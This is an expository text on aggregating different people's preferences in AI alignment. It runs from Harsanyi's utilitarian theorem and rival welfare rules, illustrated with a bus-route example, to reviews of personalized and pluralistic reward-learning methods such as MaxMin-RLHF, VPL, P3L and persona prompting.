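In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a different reason for maximising a weighted sum, based on what it means for a society to choose rationally. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) explain in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, his theorem makes four assumptions.

1. Each individual ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
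3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.
4. Everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery.

It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant. Harsanyi added conditions under which all the weights are positive.

The third assumption means that society's value for a lottery can depend only on the value each individual expects from it. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the first two assumptions imply that the toss is worth the average of the two lotteries to each individual, and also to society. Society's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the individuals' values plus a constant, because no other function of those values always preserves averages.

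Peter Diamond, another economist, objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose one dose of medicine can save either Ann or Bob, and society cares about them equally. Giving it to Ann is then exactly as good as giving it to Bob, so under expected utility a coin toss between them is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that people who care about fair treatment should count it in their utilities. Losing a fair toss and being passed over are then different outcomes for Bob, and society can prefer the toss without breaking any assumption. They can also object that if tossing is always better than simply giving Ann the dose, society has a reason to toss again after the coin lands in her favour, and it will never hand over the medicine. The first reply seems reasonable to me only if the developer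 measures how people feel about the procedure, and comparisons of finished answers or routes don't measure this.

Amartya Sen questioned what the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem mean. In expected utility theory, utilities are inferred from choices between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk as well as welfare. Suppose everyone's choices maximise the average square root of their welfare. One policy gives two people welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 49 each. The first has the higher total welfare, 100 against 98, but Harsanyi's sum adds the square roots, so it is higher for the second, 14 against 10. Choosing the policy with the highest sum would therefore not maximise total welfare.

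Harsanyi's defenders can answer that choices under risk are among the best evidence of how much people care about an outcome. The argument continued for decades, and Fleurbaey and Mongin defended the theorem's utilitarian significance in 2016, according to the memorial article *Philippe Mongin*. But the theorem can't provide a common scale for different people's utilities. Doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

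### Four rules for one bus

Averaging is only one way to choose. A max-min rule picks the option whose worst-off group does best. A Nash welfare rule picks the option with the largest product of the groups' gains over having no agreement, which here means no bus. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats it on average in a head-to-head vote.

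| Rule | Motorway | Valley road | Coast road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 6.33 | 6 | 5.67 | Motorway |
| Max-min (lowest value) | 1 | 3 | 4 | Coast road |
| Nash welfare (product) | 80 | 168 | 144 | Valley road |
| Maximal lottery | Beats valley | Beats coast | Beats motorway | Each route a third of the time |

The average favours the motorway, because the large gains to commuters and tourists outweigh what the shoppers lose. Max-min depends only on the lowest number in each column. Nash welfare is a compromise between these two. Doubling one group's gain makes up for halving another's, however large either gain was. Halpern and colleagues illustrate how Nash welfare favours broad approval by comparing a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both responses average 2, but multiplying the values for one person from each half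 gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

The maximal lottery uses only votes. Two groups prefer the motorway to the valley road, two prefer the valley road to the coast road, and two prefer the coast road to the motorway. Any single route would lose a majority vote to another, so the lottery mixes all three.

Mixing routes can also improve the max-min and Nash welfare scores if these are calculated from average values over many days. Taking the valley road on five days out of nine and the coast road on the other four raises the lowest average from 4 to 5.67. Maximizing Nash welfare means taking the motorway on about 23% of days, the valley road on 57% and the coast road on 20%, which raises the product from 168 to 206. Maximizing the average never requires mixing, because no mixture can have a higher average than the best single route.

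This works well for a daily bus, since frequent passengers will get their turn. It is less attractive for a one-time decision, like whether to build a road, because the losing group had a chance of winning but won't get another.

### When the zero is unknown

Adding 10 to all of the shoppers' values or tripling them wouldn't change the shoppers' own choices, as with the two passengers who shared a car. But such changes can affect the result under every rule except the maximal lottery.

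| Rule | Original values | Shoppers' values plus 10 | Shoppers' values times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | Motorway | Motorway | Valley road |
| Max-min | Coast road | Motorway | Coast road |
| Nash welfare | Valley road | Motorway | Valley road |
| Maximal lottery | Equal mixture | Equal mixture | Equal mixture |

Maximizing the average requires measuring every group's values in the same units, though each group can have its own zero. Nash welfare also requires a zero for each group, but the units can differ because tripling one group's values triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Max-min generally requires both common units and a common zero. Tripling one group's values happens not to change the max-min choice here, but halving the shoppers' values would change it to the valley road.

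Shirali and colleagues found that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives a well-defined objective, because Bradley–Terry comparisons determine the scale of each group's rewards but not their zero point. In their proof, they consider any rule $f$ that scores an option from the vector $r$ of the groups' rewards for it.

1. The data can't distinguish $r$ from $r + c$, where $c$ contains any constant for each group. The rule must therefore rank the options in the same way whatever $c$ is.
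2. They take this to require that $f(r_2 + c) - f(r_1 + c) = \psi(r_2 - r_1)$ for some function $\psi$, so that only the difference between two options matters.
3. Setting $c = -r_1$ shows that $f(r) = f(0) + \psi(r)$, and it follows that $\psi(r + \Delta) = \psi(r) + \psi(\Delta)$.
4. If $f$ is continuous or monotone, only a linear $\psi$ satisfies this equation, so $f$ is a weighted sum plus a constant.

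Step 2 requires slightly more than step 1 provides. The exponential of a weighted sum also ranks options consistently, although its differences change with $c$. The gap doesn't matter when the aim is only to choose the best option, since the exponential gives the same ranking as the sum. Shirali and colleagues then favour equal weights, arguing that counting people unequally needs a strong justification.

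The result covers only rules that score a response from its own rewards. Shirali and colleagues point out that this excludes the Borda count, because a response's Borda score also depends on the rewards of the other responses. Maximal lotteries are excluded for the same reason.

Max-min and Nash welfare can avoid the result if each group's scores have a fixed zero. One way to set it is to include the fallback in the comparisons, by asking passengers whether they would rather have each route or no bus at all. With enough labelled answers from each group, the Bradley–Terry model then gives that group's score for every route relative to the fallback. For a chatbot, the fallback might be a refusal or the original model's answer. Using the fallback as zero makes the calculation well defined, but under max-min it also assumes that everyone is equally well off at the fallback, even though having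 no bus is worse for someone without a car.

Another way is to use the earlier scale, on which each person's utilities run from 0 to 1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls adding up such utilities relative utilitarianism, but max-min and Nash welfare can use the scale too. In the bus example, each route is some group's worst, so both the lowest utility and the product of utilities are zero for every route, and neither max-min nor Nash welfare can choose between them. Lotteries solve this, since using the motorway on about 29% of days, the valley road on 40% and the coast road on 31% puts every group 55% of the way from its worst route to its best.

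In a linear reward model, two comparisons per person reveal the distribution of types. Halpern and colleagues note that the same comparisons would also let a developer apply any welfare function. Such a model sets the zero point of the reward scale, because a response whose features are all zero gets a reward of zero. But that zero point is a convention about features and need not match anything in people's lives.

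### Learning each group's reward before combining them

An early attempt to train language models with a max-min objective came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for training on one pooled reward. It compares the value a group gets from the pooled model with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone. The gap is at least a constant times

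$$\epsilon\,(1 - \eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the data and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the largest guaranteed gaps.

The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. When two groups want different answers, no shared policy can give each group the model it would have chosen for itself. A max-min policy also leaves gaps between what the groups want and what they get, but distributes those gaps differently.

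The method first sorts annotators into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats. Then, in each round of policy training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that reward. This step compares rewards across groups, so it depends on the constants that annotators' comparisons leave undetermined.

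The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two opposed sets of preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original model, Tulu2-7B.

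| Dataset | Pooled, 10 : 1 | Pooled, 1 : 1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Max-min helped the second group on all three datasets, and the first group did about as well as under pooled training. But the annotators in the clustering experiments were evenly split, so the fairest comparison is with pooled training on balanced data, where max-min's advantage is only 2 to 8 percentage points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. Balancing the data may therefore have provided much of the benefit.

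*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids clustering by assuming that every comparison is labelled with the party it came from. The current version separates learning each party's preferences from choosing how to combine them. An example with two equal parties and three options shows why. The first party values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. In pooled comparisons all three options tie, so chance variation in the data may decide the winner. When each party's rewards are learned separately, max-min and Nash welfare both choose B.

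In this example, keeping the labels isn't enough to single out B. All three options have an average reward of 0.5 across the parties, so a rule that maximises this average would still rank them equally. If the policy can randomise, a coin toss between A and C also gives each party 0.5 on average, and max-min and Nash welfare rate it the same as B when applied to each party's average reward. Choosing B then requires a rule that takes into account what each party gets on each occasion.

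The method assumes that every party's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and that the parties' weights vary only along a few shared directions. It uses everyone's data to find these directions and each party's own data to find that party's position along them. This resembles how MA-BC shares undisputed states between experts, except that here the parties share a representation instead of actions.

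The learner then optimises pessimistically, judging each policy by a value near the bottom of the range that the data allow. A policy with an estimated value of 0.6, give or take 0.3, would lose to one with a value of 0.5, give or take 0.1. This matters especially for max-min, because an error in the estimated reward of a party with little data could otherwise make that party look well off. Zhong and colleagues prove bounds on how far the chosen policy can fall short under average, max-min and Nash objectives. The bounds require data that cover the relevant responses, and someone must choose the parties and their weights before the method is applied.

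### Nash learning

Instead of first estimating rewards, a developer can aim for the maximal lottery directly. For two responses $y$ and $z$, let the margin $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $z$. A maximal lottery $p$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\; z\sim q}\big[M(y,z)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

Such a lottery always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a symmetric game where two players each pick a response and the more popular one wins. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always chooses it. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' chances of being chosen, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, however similar it is.

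The mixture of bus routes was equal when we assumed that people always vote for the route they prefer. If they instead follow the Bradley–Terry model with the values in the table, the motorway's share rises to 44% and the valley road's falls to 19%. The tourists only slightly prefer the coast road to the motorway, so they now often vote for the motorway. This reduces the winning margin of the coast road, the only route that beats the motorway.

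Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It trains a policy through self-play against opponents based on its earlier versions, towards an equilibrium where no other allowed policy produces answers that people prefer to its own on average. The name refers to this Nash equilibrium, not to Nash welfare.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches their limit on what any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, which at $\beta = 5$ is 39% of the highest achievable average utility. The proof is short, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) restate it in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Let $W$ be average utility, $\pi$ the learned policy and $q$ the best allowed policy. Since $q$ doesn't beat $\pi$ on average,

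$$0 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[2\sigma\big(\beta(u(y)-u(z))\big)-1\big] \;\le\; 2\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}W(\pi) - \ell\, W(q)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

where $y$ comes from $\pi$ and $z$ from $q$. The second inequality replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals $1/4$, and $\ell$ is its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference in utility. Rearranging gives $W(\pi) \ge 4\ell\, W(q)$, and at $\beta = 5$ the factor $4\ell$ is 0.39.

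This argument holds however close the policy must stay to the original model, because $\pi$ and $q$ face the same limit. In the earlier example, such a limit led standard training from response $a$ to the much worse response $b$. Nash learning would compare the two directly, and $a$ wins 73% of those comparisons.

The guarantee covers only the population average, so it doesn't protect minorities. If 60% of passengers reliably prefer the motorway to every other route, the maximal lottery uses the motorway every day, even if the other 40% find it terrifying and would be calm on the valley road.

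Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group on a list, including overlapping groups, by letting the policy respond to each user's group memberships. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, their method had an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Roughly speaking, the worst-served group got 93% of what its best fixed lottery would have given it, up from 78%. A company could use this method only if it can serve different coffees to different people.

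### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fourth assumption, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, often fails. Passengers may disagree about how likely a road is to flood, as well as how much they mind being late.

Critch studies two people who know their beliefs differ and must agree on a policy for a shared machine. In his example, Alice and Bob's robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the robot's camera has a 90% chance of showing the cake with a red tint and a 10% chance of showing it with a green tint. Bob believes the reverse.

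Splitting the cake is worth 20 to Alice and 20 to Bob. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects to get the cake with probability 0.9, so each values this agreement at 27. Both prefer it to splitting the cake, and no policy with fixed weights on their utilities can match it for both.

In general, Critch proves that after observations $o$ and past actions $a$, a Pareto-optimal policy must choose its next action to maximise

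$$\sum_i w_i\, P_i(o \mid a)\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[U_i \mid o, a\big]$$

Here $P_i(o \mid a)$ is the probability that person $i$ assigned to the machine's observations, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the expectation under that person's beliefs. A person's effective weight therefore grows when their beliefs predict events better than other people's. If everyone has the same beliefs, the factors $P_i$ are equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), a version of this work, draws the same contrast with Harsanyi.

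The weights can shift quickly. Suppose two people share a car and start with equal weight. One thinks that each overtaking manoeuvre has a 2% chance of causing a crash, and the other thinks 0.5%. After 100 manoeuvres without a crash, the second person's weight is $(0.995/0.98)^{100} \approx 4.6$ times the first's, or 82% of the total. The shift applies to everything they disagree about, so the first person also loses influence over the route and the music, although being too pessimistic about crashes is irrelevant to both.

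In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said he did not intend the result as a recommendation. People might happily accept such a policy because of their mistaken beliefs, then find that it serves them less and less. He described a conflict between fairness and cooperation, because the bets that make an agreement attractive to everyone at the start also penalise whoever was misinformed. He would like people who share control of a system to exchange information first.

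Mongin (2016, written in 1997) calls agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs "spurious unanimity". Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate it with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. If each is at least 85% sure that he will win, both prefer to fight, but they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society has no reason to follow this agreement. They require society to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. Under this requirement, society must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, using a weighted average of their beliefs.

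In the cake example, averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally gives a 50% chance of red. The bet is then worth 15 to each of them, so the robot should split the cake. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose another test, under which a change passes only if some single set of beliefs would lead everyone to prefer it. The bet fails because Alice would prefer it only if the chance of red were above two thirds, and Bob only if it were below one third.

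Restricting unanimity to shared beliefs still leaves a problem. *Bayesian social aggregation* discusses cases where people agree on a probability only because each lacks information that someone else has. The rule then requires society to follow their agreement, even though they might change their minds after talking to one another. For a shared car, it would make sense to give both people the accident statistics before averaging anything. They would still disagree about how much danger to accept, but a fixed weight could handle that.

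### Incentives to exaggerate

So far, everyone has reported their preferences honestly. But if the bus company announces its rule and asks passengers for their values, each of the four rules gives some group a reason to lie.

| Rule | Lie | Result | Value to the group that lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | Shoppers rate the valley road 10, not 7 | Valley road replaces motorway | Rises from 1 to 7 |
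| Max-min | Commuters rate the coast road 2, not 4 | Valley road replaces coast road | Rises from 4 to 8 |
| Nash welfare | Tourists rate the valley road 1, not 3 | Coast road replaces valley road | Rises from 3 to 9 |
| Maximal lottery | Tourists say they prefer the motorway to the coast road | Motorway replaces the equal mixture | Rises from 6.67 to 8 |

A group can gain by exaggerating how good its favourite is under the average rule, or how bad the current choice is under max-min and Nash welfare. The tourists' last lie is less obvious, because they vote against their own favourite to break the cycle and secure their second choice every day. All these lies require some knowledge of what the other groups will report, which passengers may lack but an organised campaign could acquire.

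The same problem affects trained models. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Zhong and colleagues propose a pessimistic method for learning from several parties, but they cite a 2025 result by Kleine Buening and others that such methods, including this one, need not be strategyproof. Kleine Buening and others also found a trade-off between encouraging truthful feedback and high collective welfare. Critch adds that people may exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement, to win a larger share of it, or misstate their beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem to affect them more.

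It is easier to get honest answers when the choice is a single number and everyone prefers values closer to their own ideal. Suppose three passengers want the bus to travel at 60, 70 and 100 km/h. If the company uses the mean, which is about 77, the first passenger can bring it down to 70 by claiming to want 40. If it uses the median, the speed is 70, and the first passenger can't lower it by asking for less, nor can the third raise it by asking for more. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, so someone who gets ill above 60 has no more influence than someone who would find the trip slightly less pleasant.

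## Can one model hold many policies?

A car with one passenger or a chatbot that knows who is typing can behave differently for each person, whereas a bus has to drive the same way for everyone on board. A conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid x, c)$ adapts to each person through its extra input $c$. Designers can also build the differences between people into part of the network or into the reward that trains it.

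| Method | What everyone shares | What belongs to one person | What a new user must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator label | All the network's weights | A label and a short vector attached to it | A match with a known operator, or records to fit a new vector |
| Latent code | The encoder and the policy or reward model | A code computed from their data | Some comparisons or recorded behaviour |
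| Reward directions | A few ways of scoring outputs | A weight on each | Comparisons to fit the weights |
| Adapter | The original network | A small set of added weights | Enough data to train them |
| Expert modules | The rest of the network | A choice of modules | Whatever the module selector reads |
| Merged weights | The starting network | Proportions for mixing fine-tuned copies | The proportions they want |
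| Prompt | The whole model | A text | A description or examples |

Each record can be labelled with its operator's number, which the network converts into a short vector and uses as an extra input. Records of red lights from every driver then train the same weights, while records of lorries, where drivers differ, train the network to vary its output with the vector. A new user has no number, so the developer has to choose the most similar operator or fit a new vector.

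An adapter is a small addition to a trained weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, but an adapter can change it with only 65,536 new ones by adding the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) shares the first of these two matrices among all users, so each person adds 32,768 numbers. Expert modules are larger pieces of a network, and a component called a router selects which ones run. If the router's input includes only the road, it will select the same module for both drivers.

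Merging averages the weights of copies that developers have fine-tuned separately:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fast}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{cautious}}$$

The user can then change $\lambda$ without retraining. If the output depends linearly on the weights, merging the weights averages the actions. Like regression, this can find a good compromise between two speeds, but it can also steer into an obstacle. Large networks aren't linear in their weights, but copies that stay close to their common starting point behave roughly as if they were.

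### A few reward directions with personal weights

For comparisons, a popular design gives every person a reward of the form

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

All users share the features $\phi$, but each user $u$ has their own weights $w_u$. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) both learn the features from many people, then fit a new user's weights from a few comparisons. With 4,096 inputs and eight features, the shared part has 32,768 parameters and each user adds eight, whereas a separate linear reward for each user would add 4,096.

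Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether the personal weights improve predictions. They split each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, then set every deviation to zero and measured how much accuracy fell. On Community Alignment, with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, the fitted model was about 3 percentage points more accurate on held-out choices than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also found no reliable benefit on PRISM.

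Results were no better for new users. With five comparisons per user, fitting personal weights made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the population average, and even with up to 50 comparisons it never improved them.

The method can find personal differences when they are strong and consistent. Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction. Personal weights then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared direction. People in the original data may still differ in ways that are weaker, less consistent or not captured by the features, but a developer can't assume that a dataset with annotator labels contains enough information to personalise a model.

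LoRe's published results also need correcting. Its released code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from its formatting. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, which only matched the pretrained reward model.

LoRe also requires the weights to be positive and to sum to 1. If the only feature measures how boldly a car overtakes, LoRe has to model both the fast driver and the cautious driver as liking boldness. Allowing negative weights solves this, as does adding a second feature that is the reverse of the first. On simulated users with planted preferences, Eldagla and colleagues' method reached 89.0% with one feature, while LoRe scored 50.9% with one and 88.8% with two.

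### Latent codes

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from 2024, replaces the fitted weights with a code. An encoder reads a set of one user's comparisons, $D_u$, and produces a probability distribution $q$ over codes $z$. The reward model then scores responses using both the response and the code. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log P(\text{choices in } D_u \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

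where $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the user. A new user needs only to answer some comparisons, with no retraining. The penalty works like the one that Datres and colleagues studied in robot policies, and it can erase information about the user in the same way.

Kim and Kim (2026) show this failure, called posterior collapse, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One of their datasets has four types of simulated user, who care about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. At every penalty strength they tried, VPL's encoder produced nearly the same code for all users. With a 3-billion-parameter model, VPL's accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for an ordinary reward model.

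Kim and Kim detect this collapse by reversing all of a user's choices and checking whether the code changes. The code stays the same in a collapsed model, but its average value changes sign in a working one. They turned this test into a training rule that pushes the codes for the original and reversed choices towards opposite values. The rule and two changes to the network together raised accuracy to 61.6%.

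A code that varies between users isn't necessarily useful. On a version of the data with only two types, most of VPL's code was active at one penalty setting, but its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the ordinary reward model. Developers should therefore check both whether the code varies and whether it improves predictions.

### P3L: from a crowd's comparisons to a personal policy

Most of this work only predicts choices. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) also train policies for simulated robots and vehicles. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), has four steps.

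1. An encoder learns to summarise a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one attempt at a task, as a vector $\phi(\tau)$. In the anonymous version, it learns to place two partly hidden copies of the same trajectory close together and different trajectories far apart. In the labelled version, it places trajectories that the same annotator preferred close together and those that another annotator preferred further away.
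2. For each comparison in the crowd's data, the method subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, because one person may like what another dislikes.
3. A new user compares $n$ pairs of trajectories. If $d_j$ is the difference vector for answer $j$, direction $w_i$ gets a weight $k_i$ proportional to

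$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma(w_i\cdot d_j)\Big)$$

4. The weighted sum of the directions, $\hat{w}$, gives the user's reward, $\hat{w}\cdot\phi(\tau)$, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise it.

Suppose there are two opposite directions, one from cautious to bold driving and one from bold to cautious. If every answer favours the bolder trajectory by one unit, the two weights are $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. The directions partly cancel, which leaves a reward of 0.46 per unit of boldness. Ten such answers give the same weights as one, because the formula averages the answers instead of adding them up. More answers help by reducing the effect of mistakes and covering more kinds of behaviour.

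The crowd's choices have less influence on the directions than the method's name suggests. Reversing a choice turns $d$ into $-d$, but PCA works with products of $d$ with itself, which stay the same. The choices can therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts and which is close to zero when opposing preferences cancel out. The anonymous encoder doesn't use the choices either, so that version must learn mainly how trajectories differ and rely on the new user's answers to find out which differences matter. This helps explain how it can work without annotator identities.

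Kalra and colleagues tested P3L in four simulated environments, with users who each cared about a single objective:

- Highway has three objectives: driving fast, staying in the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions.
- Reacher is a robot arm with four possible targets.
- Humanoid is a walking figure with five objectives, including forward speed and saving energy.
- Kitchen is a robot arm with up to four tasks: opening a microwave, moving a kettle, flipping a light switch and turning a burner knob.

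In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out choices predicted correctly. The policy score is the average reward, except for Kitchen, where it is the success rate. For VPL, the policy score is the better result from its two training methods.

| Environment | Answers P3L used per user | Accuracy: VPL | Accuracy: P3L labelled | Accuracy: P3L anonymous | Policy: VPL | Policy: P3L labelled | Policy: P3L anonymous |
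|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 30 | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% | 8.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Reacher | 60 | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 20.4 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Humanoid | 250 | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% | −46.2 | −10.5 | −38.8 |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 180 | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

P3L predicted choices better than VPL everywhere, but its policies didn't always behave well. In Kitchen with four tasks, the anonymous version predicted 72% of choices, yet its policies completed the right task only 5% of the time. With three tasks, its policies succeeded 70% of the time for the user who wanted the microwave open, 3% for the user who wanted the kettle moved and 0% for the user who wanted the light switched.

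P3L also did badly for the Highway user who cared only about avoiding collisions. The labelled version scored −11.0 and the anonymous version −20.5, compared with −6.3 for a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the data contained too little variety in this kind of driving.

P3L adapted to preferences missing from its training data. In Reacher, the training users wanted three of the four targets, and the test user wanted the fourth. After 30 answers, the labelled version of P3L correctly predicted all the held-out choices, the anonymous version 94% of them, and VPL 42%.

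The comparison with VPL is not entirely fair. Kalra and colleagues report that VPL suffered posterior collapse in Humanoid and Kitchen, but their appendix describes a different failure from the one Kim and Kim describe. The encoder began to output invalid numbers, which halted training. They avoided this by giving the encoder fewer comparisons at a time, and only one in Humanoid. VPL's weak result in Humanoid may be due as much to unstable training as to the idea of a latent code.

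P3L also trains a new policy for each user, so users share an encoder and a set of reward directions, but no single network can act for all of them. Its reported training time on Humanoid with labels is 7 seconds, compared with five hours for VPL. Those 7 seconds can't include training the policies, since each was trained for 10 million steps.

### Ensembles that match the share of people

A developer who knows nothing about individual users can still try to represent the range of their preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ensemble of weighted reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two options, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer the clip in which the car overtakes, functions with 70% of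 the weight should score that clip higher.

Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first answer and $\hat{p}$ the ensemble's share. The calibration error is the average of $(\hat{p}-p)^2$ over pairs of answers. Halpern and colleagues prove that a constant times $1/\varepsilon$ functions are enough to keep this error at or below $\varepsilon$, however large the population. A simple version of the argument is to draw $k$ people at random and give their reward functions equal weight.

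1. On any pair, the share of the $k$ people who prefer the first answer varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$.
2. The expected calibration error of a random draw is therefore at most $1/(4k)$.
3. At least one draw must do as well as the average, so an ensemble with this error exists.

For an error of 0.01, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough.

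A developer can't use the proof to find them, because nobody observes people's complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known exactly. Their practical method trains one function on the observed shares, adds another trained on the remaining error, readjusts the weights and repeats.

Tests on four datasets used ensembles of up to eight reward functions based on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Ensembles of two to four functions had a lower calibration error than any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off after about six. This comparison assumes that a single reward function always picks the answer it scores higher, so its error on a 70:30 split is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% chance, so the ensemble's real advantage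 is that each function can be used to train a different policy. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the ensemble's weights.

Some of those policies may not represent any operator. Suppose half of drivers prefer overtaking to waiting and waiting to staying behind, and the other half have the reverse order. Every comparison between two options then splits 50:50. An ensemble of all six possible orders, equally weighted, would be perfectly calibrated, but four of the six would match no driver. A third of the ensemble would rank waiting first, although no driver does.

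Halpern and colleagues also bound the weight on functions that disagree strongly with most people, but the bound is loose. Suppose the calibration error is 0.001 and the best single function disagrees with a random person on 20% of pairs. One setting of the theorem then guarantees only that functions with more than about 73% disagreement make up at most half of the ensemble.

### Describing the user in the prompt

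A language model needs no new parameters to hold many policies if a developer can tell it whom to answer for. Persona prompts do this with a short description of a person, including details such as age, job and politics. Researchers test these prompts by comparing the model's answers with real people's survey answers.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) tested personas on four American and German surveys, using six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Adding personas to the prompts brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one. Personas worked best on questions that divided people, and larger models tended to do better. The most useful attributes were those that correlated with the answer in the survey, so choosing them well requires data on the question or a similar one.

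A model can match the overall distribution of answers and still get individuals wrong. If half of drivers support a lower speed limit, a model could get the total right while assigning the support to the wrong half. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two models on more than 70,000 individual answers from an American survey. It found that personas produced no clear overall improvement and, in many cases, made the results significantly worse. The largest distortions affected a small number of questions and underrepresented groups.

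These results may conflict because they involve different attributes and measures. Demographic descriptions also leave out a lot. Fröhling and colleagues cite Hwang and others (2023), who found agreement scores of around 0.5 between people with the same basic demographics, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model given only those details can't tell these people apart and will tend to answer as a typical member of the group.

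The model may also exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of retirees and 45% of students support a lower speed limit, but the model answers yes 95% of the time as a retiree and 5% as a student. It ranks the groups correctly but makes each look almost unanimous. Raising the temperature to about 15 would correct the percentages, but no temperature would fix a model that had the two groups reversed.

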